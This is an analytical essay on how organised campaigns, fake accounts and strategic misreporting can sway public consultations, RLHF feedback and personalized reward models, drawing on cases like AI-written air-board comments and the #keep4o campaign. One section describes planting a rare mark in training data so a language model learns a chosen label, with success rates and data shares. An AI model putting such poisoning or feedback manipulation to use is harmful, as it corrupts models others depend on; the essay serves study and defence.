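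These findings show that the fraud happened, but not that it caused the repeal. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* argues that people alarmed by such comments misunderstand the purpose of this kind of consultation. An agency asks for comments to learn about facts and arguments it may have missed, so a million copies of an argument should carry no more weight than one.

The risk of organised campaigns is a good reason for a developer to read open comments for their arguments and not count them. But reading takes time, and the useful comments can be hard to find when there are too many. Officials may also treat a large number of comments as a sign of public anger, even if they aren't supposed to count them.

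### Comments written with AI

The fake comments of 2017 were easy to spot because they were crude. Shortly after the attorney general's report came out, Farrell and Schneier warned in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that AI could produce genuine-looking comments at scale.

A case in Southern California shows how hard it can be to tell what happened in a consultation. In June 2025, the board of the region's air quality agency voted 7 to 5 against putting fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually receives only a handful of comments on an item, but it had received more than 20,000 opposing this proposal through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for writing individual letters to officials.

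GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, gives less certain evidence than its title suggests. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but the reporters couldn't establish how the campaign had used AI. The board also had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened legal action, and the consultant behind the campaign said almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules.

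It is also unclear how many of the comments were fake. The agency contacted a small number of the supposed senders and five replied, of whom two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised messages could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Replies from 100 randomly chosen senders would have reduced the margin of error to about 10 percentage points either way. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 real responses would need only about 4 percent of them to agree.

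By March 2026, California lawmakers wanted the state's attorney general to investigate. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes similar concerns in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a group organised by the Bay Area Council used another AI-assisted platform, Speak4, to email members of an air quality board.

A test for AI-written text wouldn't settle such cases, for the same reasons as in online surveys. Asking senders to confirm their messages is a more direct way to detect stolen names, although an attacker who controls the email addresses can confirm the messages too.

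### How many supporters would a campaign need?

Suppose an AI developer holds an open consultation on whether an assistant should give medical advice without a disclaimer. A thousand people respond, and they split evenly. An organiser then sends in x extra supporters. If n is the number of other participants, p the share in favour and d the desired increase, the organiser needs

(np + x) / (n + x) = p + d, which gives x = nd / (1 − p − d).

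Raising support from 50 to 55 percent requires x to be at least 50/0.45, which rounds up to 112 people. If all 112 were invented and each needed a phone number at the American price of $0.26, the numbers would cost about $29. A five-point rise takes more people when support starts higher, from 59 at 10 percent to 1,000 at 90 percent.

Suppose the developer instead draws 1,000 people at random from all American adults. The chance that the draw includes any of the same 112 supporters is less than 1 in 2,000. Urging them to take part doesn't help, because only people who are drawn can take part. To raise the expected result by five points, the organiser would have to change the minds of about 13 million people. Luck in the draw affects the result more than a small campaign does, but if the public is evenly split, fewer than 1 in 500 such draws would miss the true split by five points or more.

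Real samples offer less protection than this, because developers usually recruit from people who have signed up to answer surveys. If such a panel has 100,000 genuine members and everyone on it is equally likely to be chosen, an organiser who adds about 11,100 accounts, a hundred times as many as in the open call, can expect to fill a tenth of the places, enough for a five-point gain. But if only one genuine member in ten answers an invitation and the organiser's accounts always do, about 1,100 accounts are enough. Westwood's survey-answering program suggests that one person could run them all.

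Inviting people by name from a population register keeps out fake participants, but a campaign can still urge its real supporters to accept. Suppose the developer invites 10,000 people, 10 percent accept, and those who accept are evenly split on a proposal. A movement to which 2 percent of adults belong would have about 200 members among the invited, and normally about 20 would accept. If the movement persuaded all 200 to accept and vote for the proposal, support would rise from 50 to almost 58 percent. Few organisations have that many members or could get all those invited to accept and vote the same way, and a higher acceptance rate among everyone invited would reduce the effect.

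### Random selection with deliberation

A citizens' assembly selects its members at random and gives them time to learn about and discuss a subject. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes one for AI. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three sets of principles for AI models, and developers that wanted federal contracts would have to train models on one of the three. Members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing.

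An organiser couldn't easily get supporters onto such a council, but could try to influence its members once their names were known. On a council of 100, five people changing their minds would move a vote by five points, and lobbyists would have two years to reach them. A small council is also a less reliable sample. If the public is evenly split, the council would be at least five points off by chance about 37 percent of the time. Discussion may improve members' judgment, but it doesn't make an unrepresentative council representative.

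| Design | Easiest route for a campaign | What it takes to gain five points from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Open call with 1,000 other participants | Send in supporters or invent them | 112 participants |
| 1,000 people from a panel of 100,000 | Join the panel beforehand | About 11,100 accounts, or far fewer if most members ignore invitations |
| Randomly selected council of 100 | Persuade or pressure members, or influence their briefing | Five members who change their minds |

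Frazier's council would choose from principles submitted by AI companies, research organisations and the public. A public submission would need 100,000 electronic signatures. If a phone number were enough to sign, an organiser could fake that many signatures for about $26,000. This would only put the submission on the council's list, and the council could still vote against it. AI companies could influence the process more easily, because they could submit principles directly and their experts would help compile the training materials. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check those materials and analyse the submissions, so its independence is important.

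### The people a sample leaves out

A random sample also keeps out people with good reasons to take part. Suppose one person in 5,000 has a disability that makes a certain style of answer unusable for them. A sample of 1,000 has an 82 percent chance of including none of these people. In an open call, they could explain the problem themselves. A charity that encouraged them to respond would be helping the developer, even if its methods resembled those of a commercial campaign.

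Organisers also exclude some people by design, even though a model's behaviour may affect them. Anthropic left adults who were unfamiliar with generative AI out of its sample because participants in a pilot had struggled with the task. OpenAI left out people who couldn't read English, although participants could explain their choices in their native language.

In the Anthropic process, a statement needed support in both of the opinion groups that the software found, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) isn't quite right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. A statement with 95 percent approval in one group and 70 percent in the other would have scored 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, below the cut-off of 0.723. The requirement did not give the same protection to a minority spread across both groups.

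People in a sample can still consider the needs of others. The participants in Anthropic's consultation supported a principle that the AI should be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own principles had not specifically covered. The model trained on the public's principles also improved more on disability bias than on most other kinds of bias. This is encouraging, but a developer wouldn't learn from such a general principle that tables and emoji cause trouble for screen readers.

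One solution is to let anyone submit arguments and proposals, but have a random sample of people vote on them. A campaign could then ensure its proposal was heard, but couldn't also supply the votes. Choosing voters at random doesn't by itself settle whether that kind of organised advocacy is legitimate.

### Who writes the questions and merges the answers

Controlling who can take part in a consultation doesn't limit the influence of the people who run it. In Anthropic's consultation, the researchers wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by the company's existing principles. They think these made little difference, because participants added many more. But the first participants had to vote on every statement before they could write their own, so the researchers' examples may have shaped what those participants wrote.

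The researchers also decided what counted as relevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that the model had no way to do so, even though the statement expressed a real view about how an AI should behave. They merged similar statements by hand, which stopped anyone from gaining influence by submitting an idea many times but also let the researchers decide which differences mattered. They set the cut-off so that the public's principles would contain 95 distinct ideas, as Anthropic's did, and left the model to resolve conflicts between those ideas.

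To reduce the effect of personal judgment, the researchers set the moderation rules in advance, had two or three people work independently on parts of the process, and published the anonymised data and code. Outsiders can therefore check how a different cut-off would have changed the result, but not how people would have voted on questions the researchers never asked.

OpenAI had similar influence over its consultation. The company chose the prompts, and participants could only rank the four answers it supplied. OpenAI acknowledges that people judged these answers without weighing trade-offs, such as whether allowing erotica would put children at risk. Its reviewers could consider such risks and reject a proposal that a campaign had pushed through, but they could also reject one that most people wanted. Changes to the Spec's highest-level rules were the least likely to pass.

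Participants didn't get to vote on the changes OpenAI proposed from their answers, so they couldn't correct a misreading. A developer could show the final wording to a second random sample, along with the original text and any major proposals it had rejected. CoVal includes a partial check of this kind, in which nearly 300 new people ranked new chatbot answers. They preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score a little over 60 percent of the time. That suggests the criteria reflect some widely shared preferences, but the new participants didn't vote on the criteria themselves.

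## Does a personalized model remove the incentive to misreport?

Consultations and votes produce one outcome for everyone, but a developer could instead give each person their own version of the assistant. On the bluntness dial, the people whose ideals are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 would each get the setting they name. Their total distance from their ideals would fall from 8 under the median rule to zero, and nobody could do better by lying.

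A personalized model should remove the incentive to misreport, because someone whose report changes only their own model, and who cares only about that model, has no need to counteract other people's reports. This fits Wojtowicz and colleagues' account of strategyproof rules as menus, because everyone chooses from the whole scale, whatever anyone else reports. But the argument assumes that the models are truly separate, that people don't mind what other people's assistants say, and that the provider tries to give each person what they ask for.

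### What personal models still share

Most people give too little feedback to train a reward model of their own. Park and colleagues therefore split each person's reward model into two parts, a short list of features that everyone shares and a personal set of weights on those features. The developer learns the features from all the labelers' comparisons. Suppose 4,096 numbers describe each answer, and the developer condenses them into 10 shared features. For 1,000 people, the developer then has to estimate about 51,000 numbers, compared with about 4.1 million for separate models.

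One labeler's choices can affect other people's models through the shared features. If hardly any labeler's choices depended on warmth, for example, the ten features might leave it out, and later users couldn't have their models adjusted for it. Newcomers have less influence because Park and colleagues estimate only a newcomer's weights and leave the features unchanged. A newcomer's report therefore changes nobody else's model unless the developer later retrains on it.

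Developers may also deliberately keep personal models close together. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt reward models to individual users, describes a tension between individual preferences and shared ethical boundaries. It suggests training penalties that keep personal models within acceptable limits. A crude version would set each person's bluntness halfway between the number they report and the group's average. The person at 8 would get 6.5 by reporting honestly and 7.7 by reporting 10, and everyone else's assistant would become 0.2 points blunter. The same lie moved the fully shared dial by only 0.4 points, so partial personalization makes exaggeration more rewarding.

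Someone also has to decide where the limits lie, such as whether any assistant may explain how to mix household chemicals. That is still one decision for everyone. Park and colleagues propose estimating each person's reward model first and then combining the scores with the formula

(1/α) × log(average of e^(α rᵢ)),

where rᵢ is the score that person i's reward model gives an answer. As α approaches zero, the result approaches the plain average. A large negative α brings it close to the lowest score, which protects whoever is worst off.

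The choice of α also affects how much a lie can change the result. Suppose two people score an answer at 1 and 0. The average is 0.5, and the formula with α = −5 gives 0.14. If the second person falsely claims a score of −1, the average falls by 0.5, but the formula's result falls by 1.0. The formula protects the worst-off person by giving more weight to low scores, so it also gives more weight to a falsely low score. Park and colleagues design their VCG-style payments for a single shared model of this kind, not for the personal models.

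### Caring about other people's assistants

The four people who wanted the assistant to refuse questions about household chemicals would gain little from a model that refused only them. Others may want everyone's assistant to describe a politician or a war in a certain way. Such wishes give people a reason to misreport when the models share something, or when the provider uses one person's behaviour to predict what others will like. If the models are truly separate, the wishes give no such reason, because a lie can't change what anyone else hears.

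Recommender systems, which choose videos, songs or posts for each user, often make such predictions. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) includes a survey of 100 people who use platforms with these systems, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other users' feeds. Some activists do this to boost material they believe a platform suppresses. The survey is too small to show how common this is, and *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) expects most users not to behave strategically. Still, the survey suggests that some people with a personal feed also try to shape other people's.

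### Two models for five people

Fine-tuning a language model for every user may be impractical, so Park and colleagues also propose training one model for each group of similar people. Their method fits a reward model to each group and assigns each person to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices. Using more groups gives a closer fit but leaves less data for each group. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found that separate reward models better matched the preferences of groups of workers, but left open whether the improvement justified the extra computing.

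People in the same group can still gain by misreporting. Suppose five people have ideals of 1, 2, 6, 9 and 10, and the developer can afford two models. The developer groups the reports to make the total squared distance from each group's average as small as possible. This puts 1 and 2 in one group and 6, 9 and 10 in the other, with models at 1.5 and 8.33. If the person at 9 reports 10, the second model moves to 8.67, which is closer to that person's ideal. The move also increases the model's distance from the ideal of the person at 6, from 2.33 to 2.67.

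The person at 6 can also gain by lying, but only slightly. If everyone else is honest, reporting 5.6 brings the second model down to 8.2. Reporting 5 would be a mistake, because the developer would then group this person with the people at 1 and 2 and give all three a model at 2.67.

When a developer chooses a single setting by taking the median of everyone's reports, honesty is each person's best strategy. This is no longer true when each group gets its own median, because people can lie to change the groups. Suppose four people's ideal settings are 1, 5, 5 and 8, and the developer chooses the two groups that minimize the total distance between reports and their group's median. If everyone is honest, the groups are {1} and {5, 5, 8}, and the person at 8 gets a model set to 5. If that person reports 10 instead, the groups become {1, 5, 5} and {10}, and they get a model set to 10, which is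 closer to their ideal.

| | Groups | Models | Distance for the person at 8 | Distance for the person at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 1 / 5, 5, 8 | 1 and 5 | 3 | 0 |
| The person at 8 reports 10 | 1, 5, 5 / 10 | 5 and 10 | 2 | 4 |

By exaggerating, the person at 8 gets a model to themselves, and the person at 1 loses theirs.

The developer could avoid this by choosing a fixed set of models first and then letting each person pick one. Honesty would then be the best strategy, since no one's choice would change which models are available. But the developer still has to decide which models to offer, and anyone consulted about that could gain by lying.

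### How people behave towards recommender systems

Even someone with a fully personal model may want to control what the system learns about them. The best evidence comes from recommender systems, which have offered personalization for much longer than chatbots have.

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it, 657 of whom were included in the analysis. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others thought the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing.

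People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most. Participants who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't. The songs didn't depend on anyone's behaviour, so differences in what the algorithm played can't explain these results.

The experiment shows that people adapt their feedback to the effect they expect it to have, but it doesn't show that the feedback is false. Someone who expects a recommendation may take more care to rate songs honestly, in which case personalization could improve the data.

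The clearest signs of misreporting come from the survey afterwards. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so they wouldn't get too many similar ones. About 47 percent of participants reported such strategies on the platforms they normally use. That figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

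Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users and found that nearly 60 percent tried to influence their future feeds. Many did so openly, for example by watching what they wanted more of or using likes and follows. But some watched videos that didn't interest them, or avoided subjects on TikTok that they cared about elsewhere. About 30 percent said they would behave differently in a private mode that didn't record what they watched.

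It is less clear how well these tactics work. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) describes complaints from users who still see unwanted videos on their personal feed after marking them "not interested". Cen and colleagues point out that likes may rise when recommendations get worse, because users are trying to correct them. A company that took the extra likes as approval would keep the worse algorithm.

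### Hiding a taste from a helpful system

Even a provider that shares its users' goals may give them a reason to mislead it. Haupt and colleagues model a platform that shows new users equal amounts of mainstream, majority and minority content, then recommends one kind based on what they watched. In their example, people who watch mainstream content but no minority content get majority recommendations.

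Suppose a minority user enjoys 90 percent of mainstream and minority items but nothing aimed at the majority. If later recommendations matter twice as much as the trial, watching everything they enjoy gives the user a total of about 2.05 on the model's scale. Skipping all mainstream items gives 2.10. The user misses some items they would have enjoyed during the trial, but the platform then never mistakes them for a majority user and always recommends minority content.

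Haupt and colleagues also conclude that this user would watch minority items they dislike. That doesn't follow in the example, since skipping mainstream items is enough to get the right recommendations. But some people in their survey say they do watch things they dislike for that purpose.

They also argue that this behaviour hurts other members of the same group, because the platform comes to treat the group's tastes as narrower than they are. One remedy is to promise users that watching mainstream content won't affect their recommendations. Minority users could then watch it freely, but the platform would have less information to tell the groups apart.

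### When the provider wants something else

People have more reason to manage what a system learns when the provider benefits from giving them something other than what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that charges for each call. An engineer may want a quick answer, while the provider earns more from a long conversation. Likewise, a therapy chatbot might keep people talking by affirming what they say, even if this delays their progress.

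In Shirali's model, the algorithm favours whatever keeps people engaged longest. Users can steer it by refusing tempting content, but they then lose whatever that content was worth to them. Let b be the value of the content a user prefers and a the value of the tempting content. When other users' behaviour leads the algorithm to offer the tempting content by default, refusing it pays only for someone who plans ahead over more than

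b / (b − a)

interactions. If a quick answer is worth 10 to the engineer and a long conversation 8, the engineer has to look more than 5 interactions ahead. If the long conversation is worth 9, the figure rises to 10. Less patient users do better in their own eyes by accepting what the algorithm offers, which teaches it to offer more of the same.

A button that lets users show disinterest at a small loss of utility makes steering easier. If long conversations last twice as long as quick ones and pressing the button lowers the engineer's utility by 1, the required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. These results are purely theoretical and assume that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm has complete information about how each type of user behaves.

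### Exaggerating to be understood

Personalized reward models for chatbots may give people a further reason to exaggerate, because the models often predict wrongly what people want. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well existing reward models account for individual preferences, and the best was about 76 percent accurate. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several small reward models to score personalized answers. The scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Trained human annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so part of the difficulty lies in the task.

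People also see few chances to correct a mistake. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that a personalized reward model has to infer a new user's tastes from a few past comparisons, because retraining it for each user isn't practical. A user whose assistant keeps giving long answers may therefore choose the shortest answer every time, even when it leaves out something useful. Like the listener who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated, this user is trying to help the system rather than outvote other users.

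A user who exaggerates a preference for short answers doesn't harm others as long as the exaggeration affects only that user's assistant. But if the developer later adds the user's comparisons to the training data for a shared model, everyone's answers may become too short.

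## Where does advocacy end and manipulation begin?

Other people don't have much reason to object to how someone rates answers if the ratings affect only that person's own assistant. They have more reason when the model is shared, especially if a group organises. A charity for blind people might ask its members to rate answers that their screen readers can't handle, and a company might ask people to praise answers that mention its product. Both campaigns are organised and both would shift the ratings, so organising alone can't explain why one is acceptable and the other isn't.

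### Four tests

People who try to draw the line usually ask one or more of these questions:

- Sincerity: do people report what they really think?
- Equal counting: does each person count once?
- Disclosure: does the group reveal who organises and funds it?
- Truth: are the campaign's factual claims correct?

| Case | Sincerity | Equal counting | Disclosure | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user group urges members to rate honestly | Pass | Pass | Pass if the appeal is public | Depends on what the group tells its members |
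| Members agree to exaggerate | Fail | Pass | Usually fail | Fail if they present the ratings as honest |
| A firm pays for favourable ratings | Usually fail | Pass if each rater is a different person | Fail if it hides the payment | Depends on what the firm claims |
| One actor uses many accounts | May pass | Fail | Fail | Fail, because the actor claims to be many people |

The tests can conflict. If the charity wrongly told its members that the developer planned to drop support for screen readers, their angry ratings would be sincere but based on a falsehood. Members could also agree to exaggerate their ratings but announce it publicly as a protest, which would let the developer discount those ratings.

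Payment alone doesn't make ratings illegitimate, since developers pay labelers too. But developers pay regardless of which answer labelers give, while the firm in the table pays for a particular answer.

Equal counting is the easiest test to enforce because a developer can check identities, with some effort, but can't check what people really think. Whether the developer should also demand sincerity depends on whether strategic voting wrongs anyone.

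### Is strategic voting wrong?

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the Borda count to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770. When critics pointed out that voters could manipulate it, he replied that he had intended it only for honest men. On this view, strategic voters get their way by deceiving the others. When the person at 8 on the bluntness dial reported 10, the person at 2 ended up further from their ideal and had no way of knowing why.

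*In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) argues that much strategic voting isn't dishonest. In the 2000 American presidential election, some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore to stop George W. Bush, because they preferred Gore among the candidates who could win. Dowding and van Hees call this sincere manipulation. The two people who preferred a warning about household chemicals but voted for "answer" did the same thing.

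They also prove which rules make insincere manipulation unnecessary. Under these rules, any group that can gain by misreporting can do so by putting the outcome it is aiming for at the top of its ballots. A rule has this property exactly when a winning option still wins after some people move it to the top of their rankings, however they reorder the other options. Plurality has this property because moving the winner to the top can only add to its votes.

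The Borda count rewards lies that are insincere even by this generous definition. In the earlier example of five people, A won after two of its supporters falsely ranked C above B. If those two had kept A first but ranked B second, B would have won. They never wanted C, so their lie was insincere. The exaggerated 10 on the bluntness dial was also insincere, because the person who reported it wanted 8. The defence therefore doesn't cover the lies that matter most for RLHF, where reward models approximately follow the Borda count.

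Dowding and van Hees have a second defence that also covers insincere votes. They respond to five objections from the 1973 doctoral thesis of Mark Satterthwaite, co-discoverer of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. He argued that strategic voting favours skilled voters, wastes effort finding out what others want, encourages people to hide their preferences, obscures politicians' voting records and makes results hard to predict. Dowding and van Hees reply that most of these problems come from unequal information. They also argue that strategic voters have to learn how the rule works and what their fellow citizens think, which is good for democracy. The Nader supporters who switched also had only one vote each, like everyone else. But Dowding and van Hees concede that manipulation may do great harm in some cases.

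Their argument suits elections better than AI feedback. A labeler who sees two answers at a time can't find out how the developer combines people's choices, or discuss them with other labelers, so labelers learn little from the temptation to vote strategically. Organised groups can learn more, which gives them an advantage over everyone else. False reports also mislead developers about what people want, even when they cancel out, as they do on the bluntness dial. The argument is stronger for a public consultation with a published rule and open debate.

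### Coordinated data as bargaining power

Some researchers defend coordinated false data on different grounds. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, start from the position of gig workers, whom platforms rank and sort by algorithm. One worker supplies too little data to change the algorithm, but a group may supply enough. In their main example, a platform trains a model to tag freelancers' résumés with skills:

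1. The group picks a mark that résumés rarely contain, such as an unusual dash.
2. Members put the mark in their résumés and label them with the skill the group has chosen.
3. The platform trains its model on everyone's résumés.
4. The model learns to give that skill to any résumé with the mark.

Let α be the group's share of the data and ξ the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the mark. Let Δ, which is at most 1, measure how strongly ordinary data favour some other label for marked résumés. If the model fits the data perfectly, the tactic works on at least this share of résumés:

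1 − Δξ(1 − α)/α.

If one ordinary résumé in a thousand contains the mark, a group with 1 percent of the data supplies about ten of every eleven marked résumés. Even when Δ is 1, the formula guarantees success about 90 percent of the time. The group only has to outnumber the other people who use the mark.

Hardt and colleagues used nearly 30,000 real résumés to test whether a group could control a skill tag predicted by a small language model by altering some of its training data. Altering fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5 percent of the training data, gave the group consistent control over the tag. Members who could change only the text, and not the tag, needed to alter about 10 percent of the résumés that already had the tag, or between 1 and 5 percent of all résumés. The model then included the skill among its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first.

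*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a music recommender built on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Participants added the same song to their playlists, and the system recommended it more often, while other users' recommendations hardly changed. Neither experiment involved a chatbot trained on people's comparisons, where other people's honest choices on the same question would compete with the group's.

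Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because the workers are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the firm's. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work on data strikes and other ways users can gain leverage from their data. As with a trade union, people may prefer to let others do the work. If taking part has a cost c and outsiders get a share γ of the benefit, joining is worthwhile only when the group's success exceeds c/(1 − γ). With a cost of 0.2 and outsiders getting half the benefit, success has to exceed 0.4. Someone may have to subsidise the group until it reaches that level, so disclosure of funding matters even for a workers' campaign.

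The comparison with a union is weaker in two ways. Unlike a strike, which puts pressure on an employer who knows about it, a hidden mark works only until the platform notices and deletes it. The tactic can also hurt people who have no power over the group, such as freelancers who compete for the same jobs but don't know about the mark. This second problem is more serious for a shared AI, where the group is often working against other users rather than the company. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the model to several groups acting on one classifier, which is closer to the case of a shared AI.

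### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best-known campaign by chatbot users relied on public pressure instead of altered data. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model as an option for paying users.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13 percent described the model as part of the writer's work, and about 27 percent described an emotional attachment to it. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model, whatever they thought of GPT-5.

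In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The campaign's demands broadened over these months. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46 percent called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 percent for access to GPT-4o, and 21 percent for an end to changes in the model's behavior. Checks on the accuracy of this classification are still preliminary.

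ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese account from October 2026, reports that supporters of GPT-4o gathered 23,930 signatures on a petition, posted proof of cancelled subscriptions and flooded the comments on a livestream by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. About 30 people held a vigil outside the company's offices. Users in China wrote to investors including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. Some supporters later asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, so that others could keep it going.

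OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on schedule, partly because, it said, only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). Campaigners replied that free users couldn't choose it and that the system kept switching others to GPT-5. OpenAI also wrote that the earlier feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it said had a better personality and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. A small group had therefore influenced models that everyone used, although it failed to save GPT-4o.

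The campaign does well on most of the tests. Its supporters seem to have meant what they wrote, and they organised in public. It does worst on equal counting, because Wu's posts came from only 6,270 accounts. A developer who counted posts instead of people would have given the average account about ten votes.

Even if a request passes the tests, the developer shouldn't necessarily agree to it, because people can sincerely and openly ask for something that is bad for them or for others. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement over GPT-4o partly because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance.

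### Meta's rules on coordinated deception

Social media companies have had to turn such tests into rules. In 2019, Meta's Nathaniel Gleicher described the company's targets broadly in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, as coordinated campaigns "that seek to manipulate public debate". Many political campaigns could fit that description, depending on what counts as manipulation. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, is more specific and covers networks of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups under common control that aim to deceive Meta or its users, or to evade enforcement. The "coordinated" version involves false identities and sophisticated methods. The policy applies regardless of content or ideology, so it covers disclosure and equal counting, while other rules deal with whether a campaign's claims are true.

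One actor with many false accounts clearly meets this definition, but real people who agree to exaggerate under their own names probably would not. Meta also forbids advertisers from using inauthentic accounts to deceive people about the "origin, popularity, or purpose" of content, which would cover a firm that used such accounts to present paid praise as spontaneous.

Mass reporting, which Meta prohibits, is closer to the manipulation of AI feedback. Meta defines it as a coordinated effort to abuse its reporting system and get content wrongly taken down. The definition doesn't require false accounts, so it can cover real people who make false reports together. But Meta has to judge whether the reports were wrong, and it may be unable to tell a hundred people who honestly find a post abusive from a hundred who have agreed to silence its author. Gleicher (2020), in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*,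 acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour.

### Mistaking honest agreement for coordination

A developer who looks for accounts with unusually similar ratings faces the same difficulty. Suppose 10,000 accounts rate an assistant. One actor controls 100 of them, and another 300 belong to screen-reader users who all mark down answers with tables. A filter removes 95 of the 100 false accounts, but also 240 of the 300 screen-reader users, because their ratings are almost as similar. Even if it removes nobody else, about 72 percent of the accounts it removes are honest. The screen-reader users' share of the ratings falls from 3 percent to 0.6 percent.

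If the developer flags only accounts that agree on nearly everything, this helps the attacker more than the minority. An attacker who knows about the filter can add a few random disagreements to each account, while honest people don't know that they need to disguise their agreement.

Timing isn't a reliable sign either. Posts about GPT-4o surged when OpenAI removed the model in August 2025 and again when it retired the model in February 2026, as one would expect when people react to the same news. Members of a charity may all leave ratings within an hour of receiving its newsletter. X's check for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together could make similar mistakes.

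Some supporters of GPT-4o objected to being dismissed as fake accounts or spam. Wu groups these objections with complaints about labels such as "addicted" and "delusional", and the combined category appeared in 13 percent of posts with a specific demand. The figure doesn't show how often people accused supporters of being fake accounts or spam, or whether the accusation was ever correct.

Caps on influence hold back honest groups too, and *Crowding Out The Noise* examines this conflict for collective action under differential privacy.

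Links between accounts are better evidence of manipulation than similar opinions. A hundred accounts that share a payment card or a device probably belong to one person, but a dislike of tables may be all that a hundred separate users have in common. The developer could set suspicious ratings aside instead of deleting them, and ask a sample of the people behind them to confirm who they are and explain their ratings. Some honest people would refuse, particularly on political subjects. But a screen-reader user who replies can show the developer what goes wrong with a table, and the developer can then test for that problem regardless of how many accounts complained.
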